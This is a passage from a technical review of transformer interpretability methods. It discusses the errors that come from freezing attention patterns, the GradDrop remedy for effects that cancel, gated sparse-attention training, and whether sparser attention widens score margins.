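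Freezing the attention patterns of heads that help answer the same question may well cause errors in the same direction. In the banana example, changing "yellow" to "red" makes the concordance and discordance heads both push the answer towards "No", and freezing leaves out both effects.

Errors from different heads can also cancel. If one head's error is 0.3 and another's is −0.3, freezing both gives the right total for the layer, while recomputing only one of them leaves an error of 0.3. An analyst who unfreezes heads one by one can therefore make the prediction worse before it gets better. The same two errors may not cancel under another perturbation.

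Kramár and colleagues describe a related problem between layers. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the output directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If an analyst overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the total comes out at 0.01, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is. Frozen patterns can also cause this error, because they distort indirect effects that pass through attention.

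Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's contribution blocked, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. This reveals effects that cancelled in the full estimate. The extra passes help less when the analyst averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the components their method ranked low, which puts a statistical limit on the largest effect it could have missed. The same kind of check would suit a model with too many frozen heads to test individually.

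### Training models to attend more sparsely

An analyst can also change the model so that there are fewer attention weights to check. Draye and colleagues add a binary gate to every connection between two tokens, and a closed gate sets that connection's attention weight to exactly zero. They then train the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss below a target.

| Model | Connections left | Original loss | Target loss |
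|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, which allow perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo-7B. These tests used short texts, of 64 and 512 tokens. In a preliminary test with a context of 8,192 tokens, Llama 3.2 1B kept about 0.4% of its connections and did about as well as the ordinary model on two retrieval tasks, with accuracies of 0.919 against 0.918 on one and 0.922 against 0.925 on the other.

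Sparse models are much easier to trace. Accounting for 90% of GPT-2's behaviour when copying a string of letters took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. When completing "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carry 80% of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Computing an attribution graph with each link divided among the heads took minutes instead of hours.

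The sparse model relies on partly different heads and connections from the original. The most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40% to 50%, and the individual connections by only 5% to 10%, where randomly matched heads would give 2% to 5%. The retraining took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B on a single GPU.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, compares this with training models whose parameters are mostly zero. Such training also produces much smaller circuits, but it is unstable and hard to scale.

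A milder method is to penalise broad attention without blocking any connections. *First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (Diederich, 2025) tested this on a two-layer model. Mean attention entropy fell from 7.18 to 5.36 bits, which still leaves about 41 effective positions, down from 145. The paper reports that a medium penalty gave the best performance, with 84.7% of next words predicted correctly. A model this small is very unlikely to reach that accuracy in ordinary next-word prediction, so the result is weak evidence of how much the penalty harms performance.

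### Does sparser attention widen score margins?

In an ordinary head, a higher top weight guarantees a wider minimum margin, because the margin is at least the log-odds of that weight. For a weight of 0.95 on one of 1,000 positions, *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that the highest score is at least 9.85 above the lowest. But the runner-up, which is usually the first to overtake, can be only 2.94 behind.

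Even the first guarantee fails for the gates used by Draye and colleagues. A gate opens with probability sigmoid(q · k), while the softmax uses q · k / √d. In GPT-2, d is 64, so differences between attention scores are only an eighth as large as those between dot products. Suppose one gate has a 95% chance of opening and another has 5%. Their dot products differ by 5.9, but their attention scores differ by only 0.74, so the softmax gives the first position just 2.1 times the weight of the second. Because a gate can be almost certain to open while the score margin stays small, margins can't be inferred from the counts of connections.

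Gates also add a new way for freezing to fail, because a small change in an attention score can close a gate. A drop of 0.5 in the score is a drop of 4 in the dot product, enough to reduce a gate's chance of opening from 95% to 26%. And because the weights left after gating no longer sum to 1, a row's output can change even when all its values are equal. Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 10, and the second gate is closed. The output is 5. If the first score rises by 1, the output rises to 7.3, whereas in an ordinary head it would stay at 10. How often this matters depends on how close trained gates are to their thresholds, which an analyst would have to measure.

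Diederich's theory does not settle the question either, because it assumes a margin between the right and wrong positions instead of deriving it. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) gives better evidence that training can widen margins, even without a sparsity penalty. It studies gradient descent in a simplified attention model. The parameters grow without limit, and in the simplest case their direction approaches the one that separates the best token from the rest by the widest margin. This direction helps make the head more robust because it gives the widest margin for parameters of a given size. Growth alone would not make the head more robust, and neither would lowering the temperature. With several training examples, however, gradient descent often settles on a token that is only locally the best.

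Further training can also lower the top attention weight. Choi and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on images and another on text only. The median log-odds of the top weight fell from 0.41 to 0.20 during image training but stayed between 0.58 and 0.65 during text training. An analyst who has decided that a head can be frozen should therefore test it again after any further training.
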